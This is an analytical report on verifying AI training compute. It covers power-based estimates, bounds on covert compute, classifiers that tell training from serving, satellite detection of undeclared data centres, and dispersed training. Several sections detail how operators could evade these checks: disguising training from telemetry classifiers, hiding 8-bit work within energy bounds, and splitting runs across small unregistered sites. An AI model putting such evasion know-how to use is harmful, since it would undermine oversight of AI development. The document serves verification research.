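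When an owner describes a site as "100 megawatts", the figure may cover only the computing equipment, in which case the site could power 78,000 H100s. It may also include expansions that the owner hasn't built yet. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) quotes an employee of a Virginia electricity company who called this uncertainty the biggest headache in dealing with AI training sites.

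Servers also draw less than their rating. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) measured the power draw of an eight-H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

| Job | Median draw (kilowatts) | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 18% |
| Training an image model, small batches | 4.68 | 46% |
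| Training an image model, large batches | 6.26 | 61% |
| Training a language model | 7.92 | 78% |
| Stress test, AI chips only | 7.97 | 78% |
| Stress test, AI chips and ordinary processors | 8.43 | 83% |

An auditor should therefore use rated power to estimate the number of chips from a site's capacity, since owners usually build for the rating, and measured power to estimate it from metered consumption. If a site draws 100 megawatts on average and each eight-chip server draws 7.3 kilowatts, the site has about 96,000 H100s. Using rated power here would give 69,000 and miss more than a quarter of the chips, although it seems the more cautious choice.

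The table also shows why converting energy into operations is harder than converting it into chips. The two image-model runs each made 200 passes through the same images, but the one with small batches used 123 kilowatt-hours and the other used 30. The small batches left the chips waiting for much of the time, and even an idle server draws nearly a quarter as much power as one training a language model. The stress test, which makes the AI chips multiply matrices continuously, drew less than 1% more power than language-model training. Power seems to level off before chips reach their peak rate, so above a certain point a chip can do more operations for little extra power.

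Newkirk and colleagues combined the Brookhaven data with published measurements of up to 64 servers training together, and fitted a formula that predicts a server's power from the size of its training job. The formula's average error was about 11%, compared with 37% for estimates based on the full server's power rating and 27% for those based on the AI chips' ratings alone. Its average error was 5.4% on four jobs that they hadn't used for fitting.

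But the formula predicts power from computation, and an auditor needs to estimate computation from power. Its input is the number of operations each server performs in one training step, and for large models the predicted power barely rises with this number. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per step raises it by about 1%. An auditor can use the formula to check whether a declared job is consistent with the electricity bill, but not to work out the size of an unknown job.

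### One site worked through

Suppose the auditor of the hypothetical site has only a meter reading of 911 gigawatt-hours for the year and knows that the chips are H100s. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.14 leaves 799 gigawatt-hours for the computing equipment, or 91.2 megawatts on average. At 7.3 kilowatts per server, that is 12,500 servers and 100,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, the chips would have performed 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations over the year.

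The ranges below are plausible rather than measured. The range for server power is based on the 11% error of Newkirk and colleagues' formula, and the range for utilisation is the one Epoch AI gives as typical for large training runs.

| Input | Central value | Range | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling overhead | 1.14 | 1.1 to 1.2 | −5% to +4% |
| Power per server | 7.3 kilowatts | 6.5 to 8.1 | −10% to +12% |
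| Utilisation | 40% | 30% to 50% | −25% to +25% |

If all three inputs were at their least favourable values, the true total could be anywhere from 8 × 10²⁶ to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The gap is enough for ten training runs at California's threshold. Counting the chips would remove most of the uncertainty in the first two rows, but it wouldn't reduce the largest uncertainty, which is in utilisation.

The central estimate implies that the site uses 2.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, including cooling. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 73 gigawatt-hours and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 7.3 gigawatt-hours. These figures apply only to H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. If Epoch AI knows a site's power but not its chips, it uses the efficiency of the site's most likely chips. For future chips, it assumes that operations per watt will rise by 26% a year. On that trend, an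 auditor who misjudged the chips' generation by two years would get the computation wrong by a factor of 1.6.

### An experiment with two chips

In 2026 a researcher tested how well electricity readings could be used to estimate the number of operations in a training job, using two V100 GPUs with a fast link between them. A script trained small language models on random tokens with 91 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the length of the text. The researcher kept the 88 combinations that left both GPUs busy at least 80% of the time, and ran each ten times. Standard software calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices.

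The estimator used three readings: the power drawn by each chip's circuit board, how often the chip's memory was active, and how much data passed between chips. It subtracted the energy used at idle, an allowance for moving data and a fixed overhead from the total energy, then divided the remainder by the energy used per operation. The researcher fitted these constants on two-thirds of the settings, tested them on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

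| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Linear formula, all three readings | 15.1% |
| Linear formula, power and memory | 15.1% |
| Linear formula, power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network, all three readings | 10.4% |

The linear formula worked better without the memory and interconnect readings. This is encouraging for auditors, because a power meter is much easier to install than equipment that monitors memory or the links between chips.

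The researcher then acted as an uncooperative operator, who could change the job but not the readings and could use at most twice the normal chip time. Most of the strategies made little difference, but the strongest raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimator missed 41% of the operations. The successful strategies exploited two general weaknesses. The monitoring software could misidentify where one job ended and another began, and the estimator was unreliable for settings unlike those used to calibrate it. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on honest jobs but also the most vulnerable to these strategies. Because the same person designed both the estimator and the attacks, another attacker might have found different weaknesses.

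It isn't clear how far these results apply to a modern data centre. The V100 is several generations old, and two of them can't reproduce the network delays and uneven workloads of a cluster with tens of thousands of chips. The energy per operation was also steadier than it would be at a site running many kinds of work, because every job used 16-bit arithmetic and random tokens, and the experiment excluded jobs that left the chips idle. Going from one small device to two larger chips may already have increased the error. The same researcher's earlier experiment on a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small Nvidia chip, had an average error of 4.5% over 21 settings.

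The power sensors sit on the chips' circuit boards and report through the operator's software, so a dishonest operator might falsify the readings. They also measure only the boards' energy use. An auditor's meter on the supply cable would include the energy used by ordinary processors, fans, power conversion and perhaps cooling, and this extra energy has little to do with the number of operations.

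Even if the accuracy carried over, it would be too low for the invented site's balance. A median error of 10.4% corresponds to a standard error of about 15% if the errors are normally distributed. With that error in the estimated computation, the auditor could reliably detect a hidden run only if it used at least 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half the site's output. The errors would partly cancel over many different jobs, but a site that spends most of the year on a few large runs has few different jobs.

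### How much hidden work a perfect meter allows

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much additional work an operator could have hidden without the total energy looking suspicious. They assume that the auditor has a perfect power meter and already knows that the declared work was done, for instance from re-running parts of it. They express the result as a fraction of the declared machine capacity, meaning all the operations the chip could have performed at its peak rate in the number format that the operator declared.

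Energy and spare capacity both limit how much hidden work an operator can do. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data are stored and the chip's voltage, so the auditor has to accept any energy total that honest work could have produced. If the declared work uses less energy than the auditor must allow for, the operator can use the difference for hidden work. Hidden operations also have to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The smaller of these two limits is the upper bound on hidden work.

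Kimpson and colleagues measured the inputs on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation, 16-bit | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules |
| Lowest energy per hidden operation, 8-bit | 0.51 picojoules |
| Uncertainty in idle and other overhead power | 41.2 watts |
| Peak rate, 16-bit | 312 trillion operations per second |
| Peak rate in 8-bit relative to 16-bit | 2 |

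The peak rates are Nvidia's published figures. To measure the energy used by declared operations, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of format, data values and storage. Changing only the data values could nearly double the energy. They measured the energy used by hidden operations by adding increasing amounts of 8-bit work to a fixed ten-second window and recording how much the energy rose.

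Let *h* be the declared work as a fraction of capacity. The range of possible costs for the declared work leaves room for

*h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14 × *h*

of hidden work. The overhead leaves room for a further

41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) = 0.26

where 0.51 × 312 is the power, in watts, of a chip doing hidden work at the 16-bit peak rate. The energy limit is the sum of the two. The spare-capacity limit is 2 × (1 − *h*), because 8-bit work runs twice as fast in the free time.

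| Declared work (*h*) | Energy limit | Spare-capacity limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.70 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

Declaring more work lets an operator attribute more of the energy used by hidden work to the declared work, but it leaves less chip time for hidden work. The energy and time limits are equal when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. At that point, the auditor can't rule out hidden operations amounting to 1.16 times what the chip could have performed in the declared 16-bit format if it had done nothing else. The ratio can exceed 1 because the hidden work is in 8-bit, which the chip runs faster.

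The worst case occurs at about the utilisation of an ordinary training run, so an auditor can't treat a declaration of 42% as suspicious in itself. The bound is pessimistic, though, because much of the remaining capacity during honest training consists of short waits for data, which would be hard to fill with other work at the peak rate. Using the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues reached, instead of the published peaks, lowers the bound to 0.91.

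An experiment also tested how much work could be hidden in practice. It compared pairs of jobs that did the same declared work and used almost the same total energy, but one job in each pair also did hidden work. The most hidden work that passed the auditor's test was 0.41 of capacity, with declared work at 0.216. The formula's bound at that level of declared work is 0.72, and the experiment fell short of it mainly because no single job could have the most favourable value of every input. The true worst case for a meter plus a check of the declared format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

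### What else the auditor would have to know

The bound falls to 0.059 if the auditor can rule out most of the operator's options. The conditions in each row below apply in addition to those in the rows above it.

| Added condition | Bound |
|---|---|
| Perfect meter, and the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared work gives its energy cost to within 0.05 picojoules per operation, with clock speed and data storage observed | 0.34 |
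| Hidden work costs at least 2.53 picojoules per operation | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout, which narrows the overhead range to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Clock speed matters because it is tied to voltage, which changes the energy per operation. An auditor who re-ran the work without knowing the operator's clock speed would still have a bound of about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say nobody can yet observe the clock in a way an auditor could trust, although an antenna beside the rack might eventually do it. The figure of 0.05 picojoules is also an assumption. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2% to 3% between A100s of the same type but didn't compare different models or cooling systems.

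The condition on hidden work is an assumption about the operator's aims, which the auditor can't check with a meter. The original 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. When Kimpson and colleagues ran parts of a real language model on real text, the figure was at least 2.53 picojoules, but they measured only two configurations, and other useful work might use less energy. A milder assumption, that anyone secretly training a large model would use 16-bit arithmetic, lowers the first row from 1.16 to 0.66.

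Even 0.059 might not be enough at a large site. The invented site has a peak capacity of 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations a year, and 5.9% of that is 1.8 × 10²⁶, still above California's threshold. The demonstrated 0.41 would be 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. These figures only illustrate the scale, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s and give no bound for a whole data centre. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter and couldn't control its clock speed. An external meter would add uncertainty about cooling and power conversion, and an operator free to choose the clock speed could hide more work.

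### Average error and worst case

The 10% to 13% error and the 116% bound are compatible because they measure different things. The V100 experiment measured how far an estimate typically is from the truth when the jobs resemble those used for calibration. The number format never changed, and the data and clock speed probably varied little, so a single figure for energy per operation fitted most jobs fairly well. Kimpson and colleagues instead assumed that every unknown had the value most helpful to a dishonest operator, and worked out what the auditor still couldn't rule out.

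The percentages also have different bases. The error in the V100 experiment is a share of the operations in one training job, while the hidden work in the bound is a share of all the work the chip could have done. That hidden work is in addition to a declared job whose size the auditor already knows. A 41% underestimate in the experiment and a bound of 0.41 therefore match only by coincidence.

Which error figure an auditor needs depends on what they suspect. If a developer may have miscounted, the auditor needs the average error, and electricity use could reveal a total that is wrong by a factor of two. An auditor enforcing a treaty between rival governments would have to plan for the worst case, and electricity use alone is weak evidence for that. Both results show that electricity use works much better as a check on work the auditor can verify in other ways.

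### Telling training from serving customers

The pattern of power use over time may also reveal a training run that the operator has logged as serving customers, which the compute balance can't detect. Training takes about three times as much energy per token as generating text for customers, because it includes a backward pass.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier based on this difference. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would need a way to tell the two apart. The classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. None of them reveals the model or its data. Collecting them doesn't slow the chip down, whereas a more detailed monitoring method increases a job's running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

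Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, with up to eight chips working together. The runs included training, serving language models, scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts short stretches of readings by a series of yes-or-no tests. It was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a chip was training. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

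A false-alarm rate of 3% is high for a large site. If 1,000 of the invented site's chips were training and the other 99,000 were serving customers, the classifier would correctly flag about 990 chips and wrongly flag about 3,000, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. An auditor could reduce the false alarms by looking for large groups of chips that stay flagged for weeks, as they would in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. That would work less well if the classifier consistently flagged particular kinds of non-training work.

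The classifier also has to detect training that operators disguise. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they retrained the classifier without one family at a time and tested it on that family. Detection averaged 95.2% for disguises designed without access to the classifier's code, but fell to between 43% and 87% for unfamiliar disguises when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

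Training spread over several chips was much harder to disguise, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. Large models need many chips, so this result matters more than the lower single-chip figures. But eight chips are far fewer than a leading developer uses, and the attackers were all on the same team as the defender.

Training takes three times as much energy per token as inference, but an auditor can't tell from a chip's power use how many tokens it processed. A chip serving many customers at once could use as much power as one in training. The classifier therefore combines readings, such as how power and memory use change together, but an evader can alter some of these.

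Reinforcement learning could cause more difficulty, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which looks like serving customers. Rahman and Tajdari don't list it among their training runs. An auditor who counted only the flagged periods might miss most of the computation in this stage, even though the EU, California and New York all count it. Conversely, the classifier would flag small fine-tuning jobs even though they may be far below any threshold.

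Whether an auditor can rely on the readings depends on who controls the chips. A cloud company can take readings directly from its chips, and customers who rent them normally can't alter the readings. But a data-centre owner who wanted to deceive an auditor could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say the chips would need tamper-resistant counters, a hardware key to sign the readings, and monitoring software protected against replacement. According to Kimpson and colleagues, counters and monitoring software with such protection don't exist yet.

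### Meters outside the chips

A meter on the supply cable would measure a site's power use without relying on the operator's chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a preprint, proposes identifying training by its regular power cycle. In each training step, the chips first compute, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. The steps repeat about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at a regular frequency. Customers' requests arrive at irregular times, so they shouldn't produce the same pattern.

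Measurements by Newkirk and colleagues support the basic idea. When eight servers trained a language model together, their power use dropped simultaneously while they waited for one another. The researchers estimate that the power use of a cluster of 80,000 chips could swing by about 24 megawatts within 20 milliseconds. Such swings strain the electricity grid, so even honest operators have a reason to smooth them out, which would weaken the signal. A run that used only a small part of a site would also be harder to distinguish from the site's other work.

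The preprint tests the method on a simulated data centre and meter, so it is not yet known how clear the rhythm is at a real site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), by other researchers, used external sensors to record the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 chip during training, serving and work unrelated to AI. The recordings include periods of training during what the operator had declared as serving, which other researchers can use to test their own detectors. An inspector at a large site would more likely have one meter for thousands of chips running different work at the same time.

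## Finding data centres that were not declared

Chip counts, compute balances and electricity meters only help an auditor who knows which buildings to examine. An operator could avoid all three by training at an undeclared site, meaning a data centre or group of chips it has hidden from the auditor. To find such a site, the auditor collects possible locations from public records, checks them in satellite images, and estimates their capacity from the cooling and electrical equipment outside.

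Epoch AI uses this method to map large AI data centres, though most of the owners aren't trying to hide them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the first 13 sites, all American, held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of those delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 the share had risen to 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The 96 sites on the map have 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, an average of 157 megawatts each. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the chips it hasn't located aren't necessarily hidden.

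### Collecting candidates

In the United States, air-quality permits are among the best sources. Data centres normally need one because their backup generators burn diesel, and the permit gives the number of generators and the power of each. Owners often install enough backup power for the whole site, so the generators' total power suggests the site's size. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup power than their peak demand. Permit applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Grid operators sometimes announce large new customers, and construction firms describe their projects in company reports.

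A search can start from a vague report. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it from their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, the researchers also found data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

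An operator hiding a data centre may use shell companies and false descriptions, so the auditor also has to look for purchases and hiring that don't fit a company's declared business. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a short forum post named after anti-money-laundering checks, proposes combining ownership records, hardware orders, customs data, building permits, electricity use and job advertisements. The full system is only an idea so far, though Ukrainian acquaintances of the post's author have built a tool that estimates a country's computing capacity from government procurement records.

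### Confirming a site from above

Warehouses and factories can be as large as data centres, so Epoch AI looks for three features together: cooling equipment with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two sites. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite, with 10-metre pixels, can show land clearing and new buildings. Identifying the equipment requires commercial images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and counting the fans requires pixels of about 30 centimetres.

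Some data centres lack these visible features. Substations are often indoors in China and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

Imagery works better for checking a known data centre than for finding an undeclared one. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, UAE, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the frame still looked incomplete in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even the largest data centres in images without already knowing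 where they are, because the buildings may look too generic.

### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the building can use. Epoch AI calculates

power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ allowance for other heat

where the allowance covers heat from power supplies and lighting. To estimate the capacity per unit, Epoch AI fitted formulas to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They use the type of unit, the floor area it takes up, and the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

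Epoch AI's estimates don't usually match other evidence this closely. In its comparisons, they ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference values. It had adjusted its model using those same values, so errors at new sites could be larger. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying cooling equipment causes much bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

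Cooling equipment can also reveal that a claimed capacity is exaggerated. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports 119 chillers at xAI's second Memphis site in August 2025, or roughly 200 megawatts of cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that later images suggested 350 megawatts, when the claimed capacity was a gigawatt. By June 2026 the site had grown to at least 830 megawatts based on a company filing, about 850 based on the cooling equipment and about 900 based on the power supply, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*.

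To convert a site's power into a number of chips, Epoch AI normally infers the chip type from the site's owner and opening date. An auditor who doesn't know who owns an undeclared site could easily assume the wrong chips. The first 100,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's older site, Colossus 1, needed 139 megawatts, or 1.39 kilowatts each, while those at Colossus 2 need about 0.85 kilowatts each.

### Following Colossus 1

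xAI built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory, so there was no new main building for a satellite to notice. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a road appeared on the site. By 2 September, a little over four months later, 100,000 H100-equivalents were running.

In July 2024 the local electricity company published a satellite image marked with an existing 8-megawatt substation and the location of a future 150-megawatt one. The Federation of American Scientists inferred another 150 megawatts from later images, which showed a third substation about the same size as the second. The electricity company had already announced that xAI had requested another 150 megawatts, for a total of 300, so this was not a blind test. The estimate from the cooling equipment alone was about 200 to 500 megawatts.

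Permits were an unreliable guide to the site's own power supply. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, but the permits covered 15. By October only 12 were visible.

Epoch AI estimates that the site has 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 megawatts of computing equipment. It could list the chips by type (150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s) because Elon Musk had published a breakdown. Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site, gave similar figures of over 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts. If the site had been concealed, an auditor would have had only the evidence visible from outside, and the highest power estimate from that evidence was 2.5 times the lowest.

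Epoch AI's estimate dropped to 209,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, while xAI was replacing chillers with cooling towers. It recovered in November. The chips had probably stayed in the building. An auditor using this method would also undercount the chips if an operator removed or disguised some of its cooling equipment.

### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on an image classifier that AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). Buskirk had earlier tried to automate this task in a 2016 thesis, *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*. The Federation of American Scientists still describes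 automated detection as mainly conceptual.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites Clymer tested or how many other buildings the classifier mistook for data centres. If the classifier found 20 out of 20 large sites, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it found 100 out of 100, that upper bound would be 3%. It missed all four smaller sites, but its true detection rate for sites that small could still be as high as 53%. No test site was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the smallest site the classifier can detect could be well below 10 megawatts.

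Smaller sites can use ordinary cooling equipment, which is a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere in this region. The last column of the table assumes 50% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common | Largest run in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 10²⁶ FLOP |
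| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor condensers | Commercial buildings of all kinds | 10²⁴ FLOP |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building would stand out. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling resembles the packaged air-conditioning units on 43% of American commercial buildings.

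A site that satellites can't pick out could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight months. A site the size of a shipping container could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in the same time.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms if the sites it looks for are rare. Suppose that a country has 100,000 buildings of a suitable size, and that ten are undeclared data centres. The classifier flags all ten, but also 1% of the others, or about 1,000. The chance that a flagged building is a data centre is

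10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

An auditor could then check the flagged buildings against electricity records. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the data centres and only 2% of the other buildings. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, nine data centres and 20 other buildings remain, so almost a third of the remaining flags are correct. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent. But a refrigerated warehouse has prominent cooling equipment and uses power day and night, so both methods could misclassify it. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged buildings pass the electricity check, 200 remain instead of 20.

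The difference matters because someone has to visit each flagged building. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites as a precedent the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities. The table shows how long it would take to visit all the flagged buildings at that rate.

| Method | Data centres flagged | Other buildings flagged | Correct flags | Years to visit all |
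|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 56 |
| Images and electricity, unrelated errors | 9 | 20 | 31% | 1.6 |
| Images and electricity, overlapping errors | 9 | 200 | 4% | 12 |

For smaller sites the numbers are worse, because there are far more buildings to check and the classifier misses more of the targets.

### Electricity records and heat

Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays high and nearly constant. Electricity companies could search their records for this pattern. A constant load of 10 megawatts is easy to see, but many customers other than AI data centres have one. Researchers estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres of at least that size worldwide (a 70% range, and likely an undercount), and most were not built for AI. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories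 also run around the clock.

Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest buildings to tell apart from AI data centres, because they too are full of chips that run constantly and need cooling. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, and some reach 500. Backup generators might help distinguish the two, since a mine can presumably shut down for a few hours without losing much money and so has less need of them. But an operator hiding a training run could also do without generators and resume from a saved checkpoint after a power cut. An auditor would probably have to inspect the chips, or at least their purchase records.

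Searching utility records also requires the electricity company's cooperation, which a government running a secret site could block. An operator can stay out of those records by generating its own power, although turbines are visible from above, as they were at Colossus 1.

Thermal cameras can show whether a building is in use. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a report by SynMax, which sells monitoring data, describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt data centre building that had supposedly started up in October 2025. The cooling units were in place but uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building wasn't operating. Unlike drones, satellites don't need access to the airspace. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful detail at that resolution but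 hasn't tested it. A cryptocurrency mine would also look warm, so thermal images are better for ruling out idle buildings than for identifying training.

Inspectors could use seismic sensors to detect underground data centres by the vibrations from their fans and compressors. The sensors have to be near the site, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion about a particular location but not to search a whole country. Vibration dampers could also defeat them.

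### Money, staff and inspections

Spending can reveal a data centre whatever the building looks like. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site costs $380 million, a 1-megawatt site $38 million and a container-sized one $3.8 million. Rahman thinks investigators could easily detect a private company in a market economy buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI hardware. They would be less likely to notice a purchase of a few million dollars, or one that a government had hidden in a military budget.

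Employees can reveal a site that leaves no public trace. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of AI chip export rules, and Rahman suggests extending them to unauthorised training runs. If each person who knows about a hidden site independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63% with 100 people but under 10% with ten. A government that screens its staff and tells each of them little could lower the odds of a report considerably.

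A report or suspicion is most useful if inspectors can act on it quickly. Several proposed agreements therefore include challenge inspections, in which one side can demand access to a suspected site at short notice.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also split a training run among many sites connected by the internet, each too small for satellites or electricity companies to pick out. Rahman simulated such runs, assuming that every site had a household-grade internet connection and stayed below 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which MIRI's draft treaty requires registration. In the simulation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much as in a single data centre. The hardware would cost tens of millions of dollars for that run and several billion for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

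The resulting model would also be worse. Small sites have little memory, which limits the size of the model, and training a small model for very long is inefficient. Rahman estimates that a dispersed run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model only about as good as a well-designed model trained at a single site with a fifth of the compute. A developer could therefore cross a legal threshold this way without matching the models that the threshold was meant to cover.

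These figures go well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published run of the kind that Rahman analyses used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold, to train a model with 73 billion parameters. That run was still far larger than the experiments that Seferis and Fist considered. Rahman based his efficiency estimates on smaller models and at most 16 copies training in parallel. He is confident that dispersed runs could pass the thresholds, but much less confident about the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP. He also assumes that the developer has up to two years and unlimited fresh training data, both of which make evasion easier.

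MIRI's draft treaty originally required owners to register clusters above a certain computing speed. Rahman proposes adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, to restrict the size of the model that a small unregistered site can hold. He estimates that a developer would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the research, says the cost nearly doubles and describes the loophole as closed. In his later paper, Rahman is more cautious and says the limit makes evasion expensive but not impossible. Even with a 50% increase, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost only tens of millions of dollars.

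Rahman also rates the main countermeasures. The ratings are his own judgements rather than measurements.

| Measure | Against companies and other groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
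| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limiting internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

He doesn't rate any of them as highly effective against a state. Even against a company, the registry would have to be nearly complete. A dispersed run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs at most a few thousand chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

### What could stay hidden

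MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a developer could keep a dispersed training run secret. The developer would have to obtain chips that had escaped the initial count, send technicians to tens of thousands of sites, and rely on every technician to stay silent. This argument is persuasive for the largest runs, but in Rahman's simulations a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only a few dozen sites, or perhaps a couple of hundred under the memory limit, few enough for a small, loyal team to maintain.

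Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic even about single sites. They think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal in one place, but that an auditor can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. They estimate that on the order of a million chips are untraced, which is a much looser limit. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt detection limit rests on one public study.

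Intelligence agencies may do much better, because they have their own satellites, informants and intercepted communications. Published work doesn't show how small a site they can find, or how often they are wrong. Not knowing what the agencies can see could deter an operator from hiding a data centre. But a treaty partner without such agencies would not be reassured, because it would have to take another government's word.

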